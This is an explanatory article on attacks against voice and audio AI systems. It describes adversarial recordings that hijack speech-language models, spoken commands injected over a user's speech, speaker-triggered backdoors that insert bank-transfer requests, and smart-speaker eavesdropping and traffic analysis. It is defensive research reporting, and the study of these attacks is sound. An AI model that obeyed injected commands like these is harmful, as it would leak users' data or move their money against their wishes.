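When the model computes a new token, its attention mechanism gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, so more weight for the user's request leaves less for the recording. Chen and colleagues noticed that the recording received less weight in failed attacks than in successful ones, so they set a minimum share and penalized any shortfall. With a hypothetical minimum of 10%, a recording that received 7% would incur a penalty of 3 percentage points, and one that received 12% would incur none.

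In tests on Voxtral-Mini, recordings optimised for a single pair of requests caused the intended behaviour for 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the behaviour. Recordings optimised over many requests did so for more than 77%. Adding the attention penalty when optimising over many requests raised the rate by only 1 to 14 percentage points, so the variety of requests probably mattered more.

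To disguise the alteration, the program convolves each short stretch of the recording with its own echo pattern, rather than simply adding noise, keeping each pattern close to a real room impulse response. To a listener, the result should sound like a recording made in a slightly echoing room.

For speech, the alteration's amplitude was about 3.4% of the recording's. The altered recordings scored 3.16 on the speech-quality measure that runs from about 1 to 4.5, compared with 2.23 for the better of two methods that add noise. However, the researchers compared each altered recording with a copy that already had ordinary reverberation, so these figures leave out the effect of the added echo. They ran no listening test, so the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title is based only on calculated measures.

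### Results on open and commercial models

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 openly available models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They tested ten target texts on each model, with 100 requests not used in the optimisation. Average success rates for the five kinds of behaviour that need no tools ranged from 84% to 94%.

Only three of the models could use tools, and average success on these ranged from 79% for the two-step calendar attack to 96% for an unauthorised web search. The abstract gives this range for all 13 models, but it comes from these three. SpeechGPT was harder to attack, with success rates between 15% and 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to influence the model. Two other models with discrete tokens have more than 16,300 each and were much easier to attack.

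The tests without tools included 13,000 trials but used only 130 altered recordings, one for each combination of model and text. They are good evidence that a recording keeps working when the request changes, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker could make a working recording for a different text.

The attack also weakened when the altered part was a small fraction of a long recording. In 97% of tests on Gemma-3n, the smallest model, altering 15 seconds of a one-minute clip made the model respond that it could not hear. The rate fell to 58% with a ten-minute clip, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%.

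AudioHijack requires access to a model's weights, so to attack commercial services, the researchers optimised recordings on models with published weights and then sent them to related models hosted by Microsoft and Mistral AI. The table shows how often the recordings produced the intended behaviour.

| Behaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral-Mini | Mistral Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
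| Claims it cannot hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Spreads false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Delivers a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changes persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For the first two columns, the researchers had a local version of the same model. Voxtral-Small is a harder case because its language model is different, but it shares an audio encoder with the local Voxtral-Mini. For each behaviour, the researchers chose 50 trials that had already succeeded locally, so the success rates for new attempts would be lower. They did not attack any commercial model unless they had the weights of a closely related model.

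### Files, not loudspeakers

Chen and colleagues supplied audio to the models directly, and they list tests on real devices as future work. Microsoft, in a statement quoted by Futurism, likewise described the tests as "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". Press coverage made the attack sound broader. Futurism asked readers to imagine a video or podcast playing in the background while hidden sounds hijack a smart speaker or a phone's assistant, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

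Playback would change the alteration. If k is the echo pattern that the attacker optimised and h is the room's impulse response, the microphone receives

(x ∗ k) ∗ h = x ∗ (k ∗ h)

The model would therefore process the recording with the pattern k ∗ h instead of k. In earlier work on speech recognition, samples optimised as audio files usually failed when played in rooms, and optimising them over many rooms helped. This might also work here, but AudioHijack's results do not show that it does.

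The threat is more realistic where a model receives recordings as files or streams. A user might upload a clip for analysis, or a participant in an online meeting might send altered audio to a note-taking assistant. Some agents also fetch audio themselves from messages and web pages, so a person might never hear it.

Simple defences had little effect. Adding a warning about injected instructions to the model's prompt usually reduced the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points. When the researchers prompted the model to check its own answer against the user's request, it caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. It almost never caught attacks that made it refuse or respond that it could not hear, because such answers look harmless.

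A detector that examined the model's attention worked better. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. The researchers then changed their attack to draw less of the model's attention. The detector caught only 69% of the new recordings, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

### Speaking over the user

An attacker in the same room may have to play commands while the user is talking. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied commands that overlap the user's speech, assuming that the attacker has no access to the model's weights. Their July 2026 benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, contains 2,160 attack samples, made with ten methods for eight kinds of situation.

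The methods include ultrasound, distorted speech, fast speech, and commands in a dialect or foreign language. Many of these techniques are old, but the injected speech also imitates a notice that the task has changed, so that the agent will treat it as the latest instruction. The researchers adjusted the volume and speed of the commands to help the agent recognize them when they overlap with other audio.

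The tests covered 11 models in a sandbox where the agents called simulated tools. Another language model helped judge whose instruction each agent had followed. The table gives results for four of the models, averaged over the ten methods.

| Model | User's task completed, no attack | Attacker's command followed | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% | 69.1% | 41.0% |
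| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 45.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 83.0% | 49.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 27.0% | 10.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable of the 11 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the least. Liu and colleagues suggest that models that perceive audio better are also better at picking up the attacker's command. Flash-Lite's low rate of following injected commands is poor evidence of security, since the model also failed more than half of ordinary requests. But Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed ordinary tasks as reliably as Gemini 3 Pro and followed far fewer injected commands, so a capable model does not have to be as vulnerable as Gemini 3 Pro.

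Success rates also varied widely between methods around the average of 69.1%. Gemini 3 Pro followed 90.5% of foreign-language commands but only 16% of whispered ones. An attacker would choose a method that works, though a voice speaking another language is easy to hear. The highest rate, 92%, was for one of the ultrasound methods, but it should be treated with caution. No microphone turned ultrasound into speech in the digital tests, so the result depends on how the audio files imitated this step.

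The attack could be noticed because it often disrupts the user's own request. When the injected command covered more than three quarters of the user's speech, agents' completion rates for the user's task were often below 20%.

### Tests through the air

Liu and colleagues also played the attacks aloud in separate, smaller tests. With the loudspeaker half a metre away, average success fell from 69% when it faced the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. The user's speech apparently came from the same loudspeaker as the attack, whereas a real user would usually be closer to the device and might drown out the command.

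The researchers also tried foreign-language commands on three more models at longer distances of 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres. They report success in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and distance. They record each combination only as a success or failure, so the results show that the attack is possible at 5 metres but not how often it would work.

Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory then used a phone with the Doubao assistant, from the Chinese company ByteDance, while the researchers injected commands. Ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them, but volunteers often noticed the distorted sounds. When the commands used dialects or similar methods, volunteers might hear a voice but not understand the command. In a separate office demonstration, the phone sent the attacker a link to its live location.

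These tests provide evidence about playback, which AudioHijack lacks, but they cover a different kind of attack. Liu and colleagues inject a separate voice or sound, while AudioHijack relies on fine changes to an existing recording.

### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues' defence tries to split the sound into two tracks, one with the user's speech and one with everything else. It blocks the input only if the second track is loud enough, seems to come from a different speaker, and contains meaningful words. It does not need a stored sample of the user's voice.

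The defence reduced attack success from 49% to 14%, averaged over the ten methods and 11 models. It worked less well against foreign-language commands and one form of ultrasound, which still succeeded 29% and 34% of the time. An attacker could also replay or clone the user's voice to pass the speaker check. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave tests of it for later work.

The number of false alarms depends on how many other people are talking. The researchers mixed 200 harmless requests with each of six kinds of background noise:

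| Background | Requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Station | 0% |
| Street traffic | 0.5% |
| Bus | 1% |
| Park | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 14% |
| Office meeting | 35% |

Someone who gave an assistant ten requests during such a meeting could expect it to flag three or four. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm flagged requests instead of rejecting them, but frequent questions would soon become a nuisance.

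### Changing the model instead of the sound

All these attacks alter what a finished model receives. A poisoning attack instead corrupts the model during training, for example to insert a backdoor that responds to a particular trigger. If F_W is a recogniser with weights W, the two approaches differ in what the attacker adjusts:

altered input: minimise over δ: L(F_W(x + δ), t)

poisoned training: minimise over W: average of L(F_W(x), t) over recordings with the trigger + average of L(F_W(x), y) over other recordings

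In the first line, the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and searches for a perturbation. In the second, the attacker changes the weights so that recordings with the trigger produce the chosen text t, while others still produce the correct transcript y. The attacker then needs no further optimisation once the model is in use.

Researchers have backdoored audio models so that ultrasound, birdsong, background noise or a converted voice triggers the attack. The attacker usually has to get the trigger into the victim's audio. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) removed this step by making the victim's natural voice the trigger. The backdoored model transcribes other people more or less normally, but when the victim speaks, it can replace the transcript, reverse its meaning or add an instruction.

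The method first trains a recogniser to distinguish speakers and then teaches it to respond to one of them. For the main experiments, the researchers used two minutes of real speech from the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of cloned speech. They tested the model on real recordings from other sessions.

Whisper-medium replaced the transcript with a fixed phrase in 90.2% of Dench's recordings and 1.7% of other people's. Parakeet, a recogniser from Nvidia, did so in 97% of Dench's recordings and 0% of other people's. For four other actors, the rate on Whisper-medium was 50% to 68%, so the main result comes from the voice that worked best. Limiting Dench's recordings to the frequencies of a telephone line lowered the rate to 53%.

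The altered model was also less accurate for everyone. On one speech dataset the researchers had not used in training, Whisper-medium's word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, an increase a company might notice if it compared the model with the original. Reversing a sentence's meaning by adding or removing a negation worked in only 35% of suitable recordings and reduced general accuracy further.

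### From a false transcript to a bank transfer

Krčo and colleagues then trained Whisper-medium to add a request for a $5,000 transfer to Dench's transcripts, which it did for 93.2% of her recordings. They passed successful transcripts to four language models that controlled a simulated bank account. Depending on the model, 48% to 82% of these transcripts led to a transfer. Multiplying the two rates suggests that roughly 45% to 77% of her recordings would lead to a transfer.

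With a poisoned version of the speech-language model Qwen2.5-Omni, the request appeared in 77.4% of recordings. OpenAI's GPT-4o then made the transfer in 94.8% of the successful cases, or roughly 73% overall. (The paper's abstract gives 96.9% for adding the request and up to 87.5% for the transfer, which do not match its detailed results.)

The attack did not compromise the agents themselves. They received the request as part of the user's message and had no recording to compare it with. Checking the transcript for a trigger would not help, because the trigger is the sound of the voice, which the transcript does not contain.

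The attacker needs access to the model before the victim uses it, for example as a dishonest employee or a supplier of adapted models. Further training on clean speech is a promising defence. In tests with two victims, it reduced the backdoor's success rate on Whisper-medium to at most 2.3%, even without recordings of the victim. It was less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni, where training on one collection of clean speech reduced the average success rate only from 46% to 32%. Including the victim's own voice in clean training data did remove the backdoor.

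Disguising the speaker's voice before transcription also helped at first, but the researchers largely restored the backdoor by including disguised recordings when they poisoned the model. A Russian news report from October, *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»* (Antipov, 2026), adds that the researchers advise confirming sensitive actions through an independent channel. The confirmation would have to show the actual amount and recipient, for example on the user's phone, because a spoken "yes" would pass through the same poisoned recogniser.

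## Privacy harms

A voice assistant under an attacker's control may disclose information about its owner. AudioHijack, for example, made a speech-language model email a user's calendar entries to someone else. Information can also leak without a forged command, and sometimes without an attacker. The table groups the harms by how the information leaks.

| Route | What the attacker learns | Access needed | Who is harmed |
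|---|---|---|---|
| Forced command | Calendar entries, messages, location, nearby conversation | A way to get a command to the device | The owner and anyone within earshot |
| Malicious voice application | Requests, habits, PINs | An application that someone opens | Everyone who speaks to the device |
| Network traffic | Activity in the home, sometimes the command | The home network or the connection beyond it | Everyone in the home |
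| Stolen voice | A voice to replay or clone | A recording or a phone call | The speaker and people who trust the voice |
| Training data | Whose speech trained a model, or words from it | Queries to the model, often with matching audio | People who were recorded or mentioned |

### A smart speaker that obeys itself

Most attacks on smart speakers need a second loudspeaker nearby. The attack in *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) removes this requirement by making an Amazon Echo carry out commands played through its own loudspeaker.

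Someone who is briefly alone with the device can pair a phone with it over Bluetooth. Pairing took about 25 seconds and needed no PIN. The phone can reconnect later, and in three test households it did so from outside the home. A remote attacker has to get the owner to open a malicious skill (Amazon's term for a third-party voice application) that plays an internet radio station.

An Echo turns down its own playback when it hears its wake word, so the end of a long command becomes too quiet to recognise. In tests, a third-generation Echo Dot never recognised a phone number played this way. The researchers then found a flaw that kept the volume up. With their best synthetic voice, the reliability score for the phone number rose from 0 to 6 out of 10 in open space, 4 beside a wall and 10 among other objects, which reflect sound back to the microphones. The paper's headline success rate of 99%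 applies only to an Echo surrounded by objects. In other positions, the rate averaged above 50%.

The researchers also tested complete actions on their own accounts:

| Action | Successes |
|---|---|
| Turn off lights | 14 of 15 |
| Call a phone number | 11 of 15 |
| Buy an item | 5 of 5, once the wrong item |
| Change a linked calendar | 8 of 9 |

The phone call is the most serious of these for privacy, because whoever answers can listen to everyone near the device. The true success rate for calls could be between about 45% and 92%. The Echo shows a green light during a call, but only 27% of 18 surveyed owners knew what it meant. A visitor who has never owned one is probably even less likely to know.

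The attack's main weakness is that people can hear the commands. In the three households, everyone in the same room and most people in adjacent rooms heard them. Esposito and colleagues also tried hiding commands in songs with the *Devil's Whisper* method, but at most 2% of the samples in any test made the Echo carry out a complete command. An attacker would therefore have to wait until people were out or asleep.

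### Voice applications that keep listening

An attacker who controls an Echo can open a second skill that pretends to be Alexa. When someone makes a request, the skill sends the words to the attacker's server, which gets an answer from the real Alexa. The skill reads out the answer about five seconds after the request. It can also change the answer or ask the user for a PIN.

Esposito and colleagues tried this in the same households and captured all 41 requests. All the participants noticed slow or wrong replies but blamed a bug. Only one restarted the device, because its light kept blinking. The researchers had described the session as a usability test of their own Echo, which may have made people more tolerant of faults.

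An Alexa skill normally closes if the user says nothing for eight seconds. The researchers kept theirs open by ending each answer with a long silence. Amazon's rules limited such silences to 10 seconds, but the software accepted more than 400 consecutive 10-second pauses, which total over an hour. Amazon rated the vulnerabilities medium severity and later said it had stopped skills from using long silences to wake a device remotely. That fix would not by itself stop someone who has already paired a phone. Graham Cluley, a security blogger, found no evidence that anyone had used the attack maliciously.

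In 2018, researchers at the security company Checkmarx built an Alexa skill that let an attacker listen to conversations near an Echo after the user's request was finished. Amazon fixed the problem, as Digital Trends reported in *Amazon has fixed a bug that allowed hackers to listen in on Alexa devices*.

The attacker still has to get someone to open the skill. One method, skill squatting, relies on names that Alexa may confuse, such as homophones, similar-sounding words, or a compound like "outdoors" and its parts. Several skills can also share a name. In a related attack, voice masquerading, a skill appears to hand over to another skill or to close, but keeps listening. Esposito and colleagues trace this attack to a 2019 paper by Nan Zhang and others.

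Reviewing skills before publication does not fully prevent this. The code runs on the developer's server, so a developer can get a harmless skill approved and change it afterwards. However, a 2021 analysis of more than 90,000 skills by Lentzsch and others found no systematic use of skill squatting.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Smart speakers encrypt the audio they send to the manufacturer, but encryption does not hide the timing or size of the packets. In *Fine-hearing Google Home*, Caputo, Verderame and colleagues (2020) tested whether this information could reveal that someone was at home, even if nobody used the speaker.

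They recorded the traffic of a Google Home Mini for nine days. The microphone was off for three days, on in a silent room for three, and on for three while YouTube videos of people talking played nearby. The videos were meant to simulate people at home and did not include the wake phrase. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Condition | Packets | Traffic | Average packet |
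|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone off | 203,596 | 69 MB | 339 bytes |
| Microphone on, silence | 216,456 | 74 MB | 342 bytes |
| Microphone on, voices | 282,656 | 173 MB | 612 bytes |

The researchers divided the traffic into short windows and calculated statistics for each, including the average packet length and the time between packets. They then trained standard classifiers to recognise the condition from these statistics. A decision tree could distinguish silence from voices with 15 seconds of traffic or 20 packets. Detecting whether the microphone was on took about 500 seconds or 500 packets. The paper describes these results as good or acceptable and gives the accuracy values only in charts.

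The results are less certain because each condition had its own three-day block, so a software update or network change during one block could also have helped the classifiers. Because the study detected sound rather than people, a television in an empty house could look like someone at home, and a person reading silently could go undetected.

The attacker's position also matters. Two of the most useful measurements for distinguishing silence from voices came from the packet headers. Wi-Fi encryption hides these headers from a neighbour without the password, but the neighbour could still see packet sizes and timing. An attacker on the home network or at the internet provider could see the headers too.

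Caputo and colleagues suggest that the speaker may send some sounds to the cloud to check for the wake phrase. The extra 99 MB over three days averages about 380 bytes a second, around 1% of the rate for uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second, so the speaker was not sending a continuous uncompressed recording. Accidental activations could explain part of the extra traffic.

Chang and colleagues classify the conference version of this study, *Are you (Google) home?* (2020), as a physical attack, although the attacker only observes network traffic and sends no sound through the air.

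Traffic can also reveal what someone asked. In *Fingerprinting Encrypted Voice Traffic on Smart Speakers with Deep Learning* (2020), Wang, Kennedy and others trained a neural network to recognise individual voice commands from encrypted traffic. It correctly identified 92.89% of commands to an Amazon Echo, compared with 1% for random guessing. The attack remained effective when it used only the traffic from Amazon's servers. Alexa answers in one voice and often in similar words, so the size and timing of its answer reveal the command even though different people say it differently.

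The 1% chance level means that the classifier chose from about 100 commands. People at home can make requests that the classifier has never seen, so its accuracy there would probably be lower. Similar methods work on other smart devices. The Register's *Encryption doesn't stop him or her or you... from working out what* (2018) describes an attack that works out when devices switch on or off, then uses the sequence to infer whether someone is sleeping, cooking or watching television.

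A manufacturer can pad every packet to the same length, but padding the 342-byte average to 1,500 bytes would more than quadruple the traffic, and packet timing would still reveal some information. When Wang, Kennedy and others disguised the traffic, their attack's accuracy on the Echo fell to 32.18%, still far above chance. Ranieri, Caputo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adversarial Learning on Google Home devices*, also found that countermeasures based on altering traffic were inadequate.

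### Stolen voices, and whether leakage comes first

Attackers can steal the voice of someone who owns no smart speaker. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2023) describes attackers who download recordings from social media or make spam calls that trick people into saying a particular phrase. Victims cannot change a stolen voice as they would a stolen password, and an attacker who replays or clones it may also harm others, such as a relative or an employee who trusts the voice.

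Chang and colleagues claim that leaking information is the first step towards more complex attacks and enables targeted control. For example, an attacker who wants to pass a voice check usually needs a recording of the victim first, as in the QFA2SR attack.

*Alexa versus Alexa* shows the opposite order. The attacker can make the Echo open a skill without knowing anything about the household, and only then collects what people say. That information can help with later commands, since a stolen PIN may unlock a protected action and a record of requests may show when nobody is home. Leakage can therefore come before control, after it, or both, and it may be the only goal of an attacker who wants to know whether a house is empty.

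### What a model reveals about its training recordings

Speech recognisers learn from recordings of real people, and some of that information can be recovered from the finished model. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular recording or person was in the training data. The simplest version uses the fact that models often make smaller errors on examples they have already seen. If L is the model's loss on a recording x with transcript y, the attacker guesses that the recording was in the training data when

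L(F(x), y) < τ

where τ is a threshold chosen from recordings whose status the attacker knows. This version needs the model's probabilities. If the service returns only text, the attacker can train a classifier on the differences between its transcripts and the correct ones.

The result can be misleading if few of the candidates were in the training data. For example, if an attacker tests 10,000 recordings, of which 100 were used for training, the threshold might flag 70% of those 100 but also 20% of the rest. It would then flag 70 training recordings and 1,980 others, so only about 3% of the flagged recordings would be from the training data. The attack is more useful for checking one person whose recordings the attacker already strongly suspects were used.

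*The Audio Auditor*, by Miao and others, presented membership inference for individual users of speech recognisers, inferring whether a person's speech was used to train the model. The method examines several recordings of the person and the resulting transcripts. It needs neither access to the model's internals nor the exact recordings used in training. Miao and others report more than 80% accuracy in a test on Siri, but outsiders cannot easily check this because Apple does not publish whose speech it used to train Siri. Chang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no privacy or poisoning attacks on voice systems, but *The Audio Auditor* had already appeared, and later work, such as Krčo and colleagues' backdoor, has demonstrated poisoning.

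Such a test can harm people if membership itself is sensitive, for example if a model was trained on speech from patients with a particular disease. It can also help people find out whether a company used their voice without permission, which was the purpose of Miao and others' method.

Training-data extraction goes further by recovering content from the training data. In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2022), Amid, Thakkar and others replaced a name in a training recording with noise and had the recogniser transcribe the result. The name was no longer in the audio, so a correct transcription suggested that the model had memorised the sentence. The model produced the correct name 11.8% of the time and some name from the training data 55.2% of the time.

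The larger figure is a weaker measure of the risk to any one person, because it includes names that occur somewhere in the training data but are wrong for the sentence. The attacker also needed most of the original recording, so the attack could fill in a missing name but not reconstruct a whole private conversation. The test used public audiobooks, but a similar attack on a model trained on medical dictation might reveal a patient's name. The researchers reduced the leakage by removing random words from training transcripts and adding noise to the audio.

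### Recording without an attacker

Smart speakers also record people by accident. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, measured how often this happens by playing 134 hours of television from 12 series to speakers from Google, Apple, Amazon and Harman Kardon. They excluded every case in which someone said the wake word. They used cameras to detect when a device lit up and checked network traffic to see whether it sent audio to the cloud.

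Across all the series, Harman Kardon's Invoke (which used Microsoft's Cortana) and a second-generation Echo Dot set to respond to "Echo" had the most accidental activations, at 0.40 an hour each. Apple's HomePod had 0.38 an hour. The highest rate in a single series was 0.95 an hour, for a Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. At 0.40 an hour, a home with four hours of similar dialogue a day would have about 580 accidental activations a year.

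Most activations were short, but half of those on the HomePod and for two of the Echo Dot's wake words lasted at least 4 seconds. One in ten lasted at least 10 seconds on the HomePod and at least 9 seconds on the Google Home Mini. Almost every activation sent audio to the cloud, but the researchers found no evidence of constant recording.

The activations were also hard to predict, as most occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeated tests with the same audio. Unclear or foreign speech caused more activations, so people who speak English with difficulty may face a higher risk. Guests have less protection than owners, who could review the recordings from Amazon and Google devices but not from the Apple and Microsoft speakers tested.

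Given these results, an unexplained recording in an Echo's history is weak evidence of an attack, because it may well be an accident. Accidents can also do serious harm. In 2018 an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to the husband's employee. Amazon confirmed this from the device's logs, according to Digital Trends.

### Legal consequences

The largest legal cases concern what companies did with recordings, rather than attacks by outsiders. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department announced that Amazon would pay a $25 million penalty over Alexa. They accused the company of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and failing to delete them when parents asked. The settlement also required Amazon to delete certain recordings and barred it from using them to train its algorithms.

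Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement filed at the end of 2024, after users complained that Siri recorded private conversations when it was activated accidentally. Some claimed they later saw advertisements for products they had discussed. The settlement offered up to $20 per device. Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over similar complaints about Google Assistant. Apple and Google denied wrongdoing, so the settlements do not establish that the companies used accidental recordings for advertising.

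Companies have also changed their policies, though not always in favour of privacy. In 2019, after reports that contractors listened to Siri recordings, Apple stopped keeping them by default and began asking users for permission. In March 2025, Amazon withdrew a setting that let owners of some Echo models have their requests transcribed on the device instead of sending the audio to the cloud. Owners can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but the audio is now sent to the cloud first.
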